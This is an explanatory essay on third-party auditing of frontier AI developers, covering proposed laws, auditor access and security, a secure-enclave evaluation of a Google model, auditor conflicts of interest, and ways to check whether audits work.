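California lawmakers introduced two related bills in 2025. SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. As introduced, neither bill required developers to commission an audit.

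The European Commission may get deeper access than anyone else outside the companies. The AI Act mentions access through APIs (the interfaces that outside software normally uses) and through further technical means, including source code. A draft of the detailed rules specified that this includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that run the model, and every kind of access that the company's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed the draft because it would reduce legal fights over what the Commission can demand. But these powers to investigate don't guarantee that anyone will examine a given model before release.

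The White House accord asks for outside assessment of safety practices, but a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. OpenAI has gone further by backing the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to host embedded evaluators, a practice that is now voluntary.

### Objections to auditing

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI. They think the field could probably cover the lower assurance levels broadly if it drew in more people, for instance by training academics and pairing small specialist groups with large professional firms. They think it couldn't yet meet full demand for the highest levels. Since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, the number of auditors is probably less of a problem than finding experts with no stake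 in the result. Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows how a large firm can supply the staff but also have a conflict of interest.

Deep access also creates a security risk, because each outsider who has it might leak a model or have a laptop stolen. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which the British defence think tank produced with Google's support, matches kinds of access with their risks. Companies can reduce these risks by making auditors work on company premises or on monitored machines.

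In an August 2026 experiment, AVERI wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, without showing Google the questions, and Google didn't want to hand over the model. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that nobody can look inside while it runs. Both sides approved the code, and the hardware attested that the enclave was running it before the encrypted questions and model went in. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the method as a way to stop models from learning the test questions in advance. OpenMined, which makes the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions in a second test.

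The security was less complete than the name "double-blind" suggests. MINT Research explains that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and that Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running, so a sceptic would still have to trust Google about what was running. The model also fitted on one chip, which the largest models don't. Even a perfect enclave would help only with tests of the model, because somebody still has to read the incident reports and interview the staff.

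Critics also worry that audits will become routine approval. Once companies know what auditors look for, they can improve those things and neglect the rest. Government oversight doesn't automatically prevent this, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing's assumptions about pilots showed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and change scope when they find something unexpected. They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the system changes materially, since a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. But models change so often that a company might spend much of the year without a valid audit, which would give it a strong reason to argue that each change was too small to count.

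The most serious objection is to auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of the companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An auditor would then no longer depend on one client, but the Forum is the developers' own association, and it describes outside assessment as something for its members to use "where appropriate." Someone other than the developers or their association should probably choose the auditors. Brundage has suggested a rule that would let companies pay auditors but not choose them.

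Good evidence for such a rule comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to commission pollution audits and normally chose and paid the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Under the normal system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

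### Which gaps outsiders can narrow

Outside checking does little to fix the shortage of trials. If ten teams each ran 4,600 conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would fall from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 15,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that bound still allows up to about 6,500 failures daily. Outsiders can, however, make sure that a developer reports how many trials it ran and didn't discard those with unfavorable results.

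Auditors can do much more about the gap between tests and real use. An auditor with AAL-2 access can check that customers get the same model and safeguards that the testers saw. One with access to usage records could compare a developer's forecasts with what the model did after release, as OpenAI has done for itself.

For slow harms, an audit before release can establish only whether the developer has a credible plan to look for them. Auditors who stay for years could check whether the developer carries out the plan and publishes unwelcome results, but even they can't learn how a year of use affects people until people have used the model for a year.

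### How to tell whether audits work

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few methods for assessing AI come with evidence that they work in practice. The Gujarat experiment could check its auditors because a second team could measure the same chimney. AI safety has no equivalent of a pollution meter, but an oversight body could assign a second team to repeat a random sample of audits without seeing the first team's conclusions. Frequent disagreement would mean that the result depended too much on who did the audit. Agreement would be weaker evidence because both teams could miss the same problems, so the body should also plant faults for them to find.

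Finding faults is useful only if it changes what developers do. Before each audit, the developer could give the oversight body a sealed record of its planned release date, safeguards and estimate of the risk. The body would compare this record with the final decision. If 20 audits changed nothing, the developers might have been right every time, or they might have ignored the auditors. The planted faults would help to show which. If auditors reported 16 of 20 planted faults, and developers who didn't know they were planted changed their plans after only two of those reports, better tests wouldn't help much, and the auditors would need the power to delay a release.
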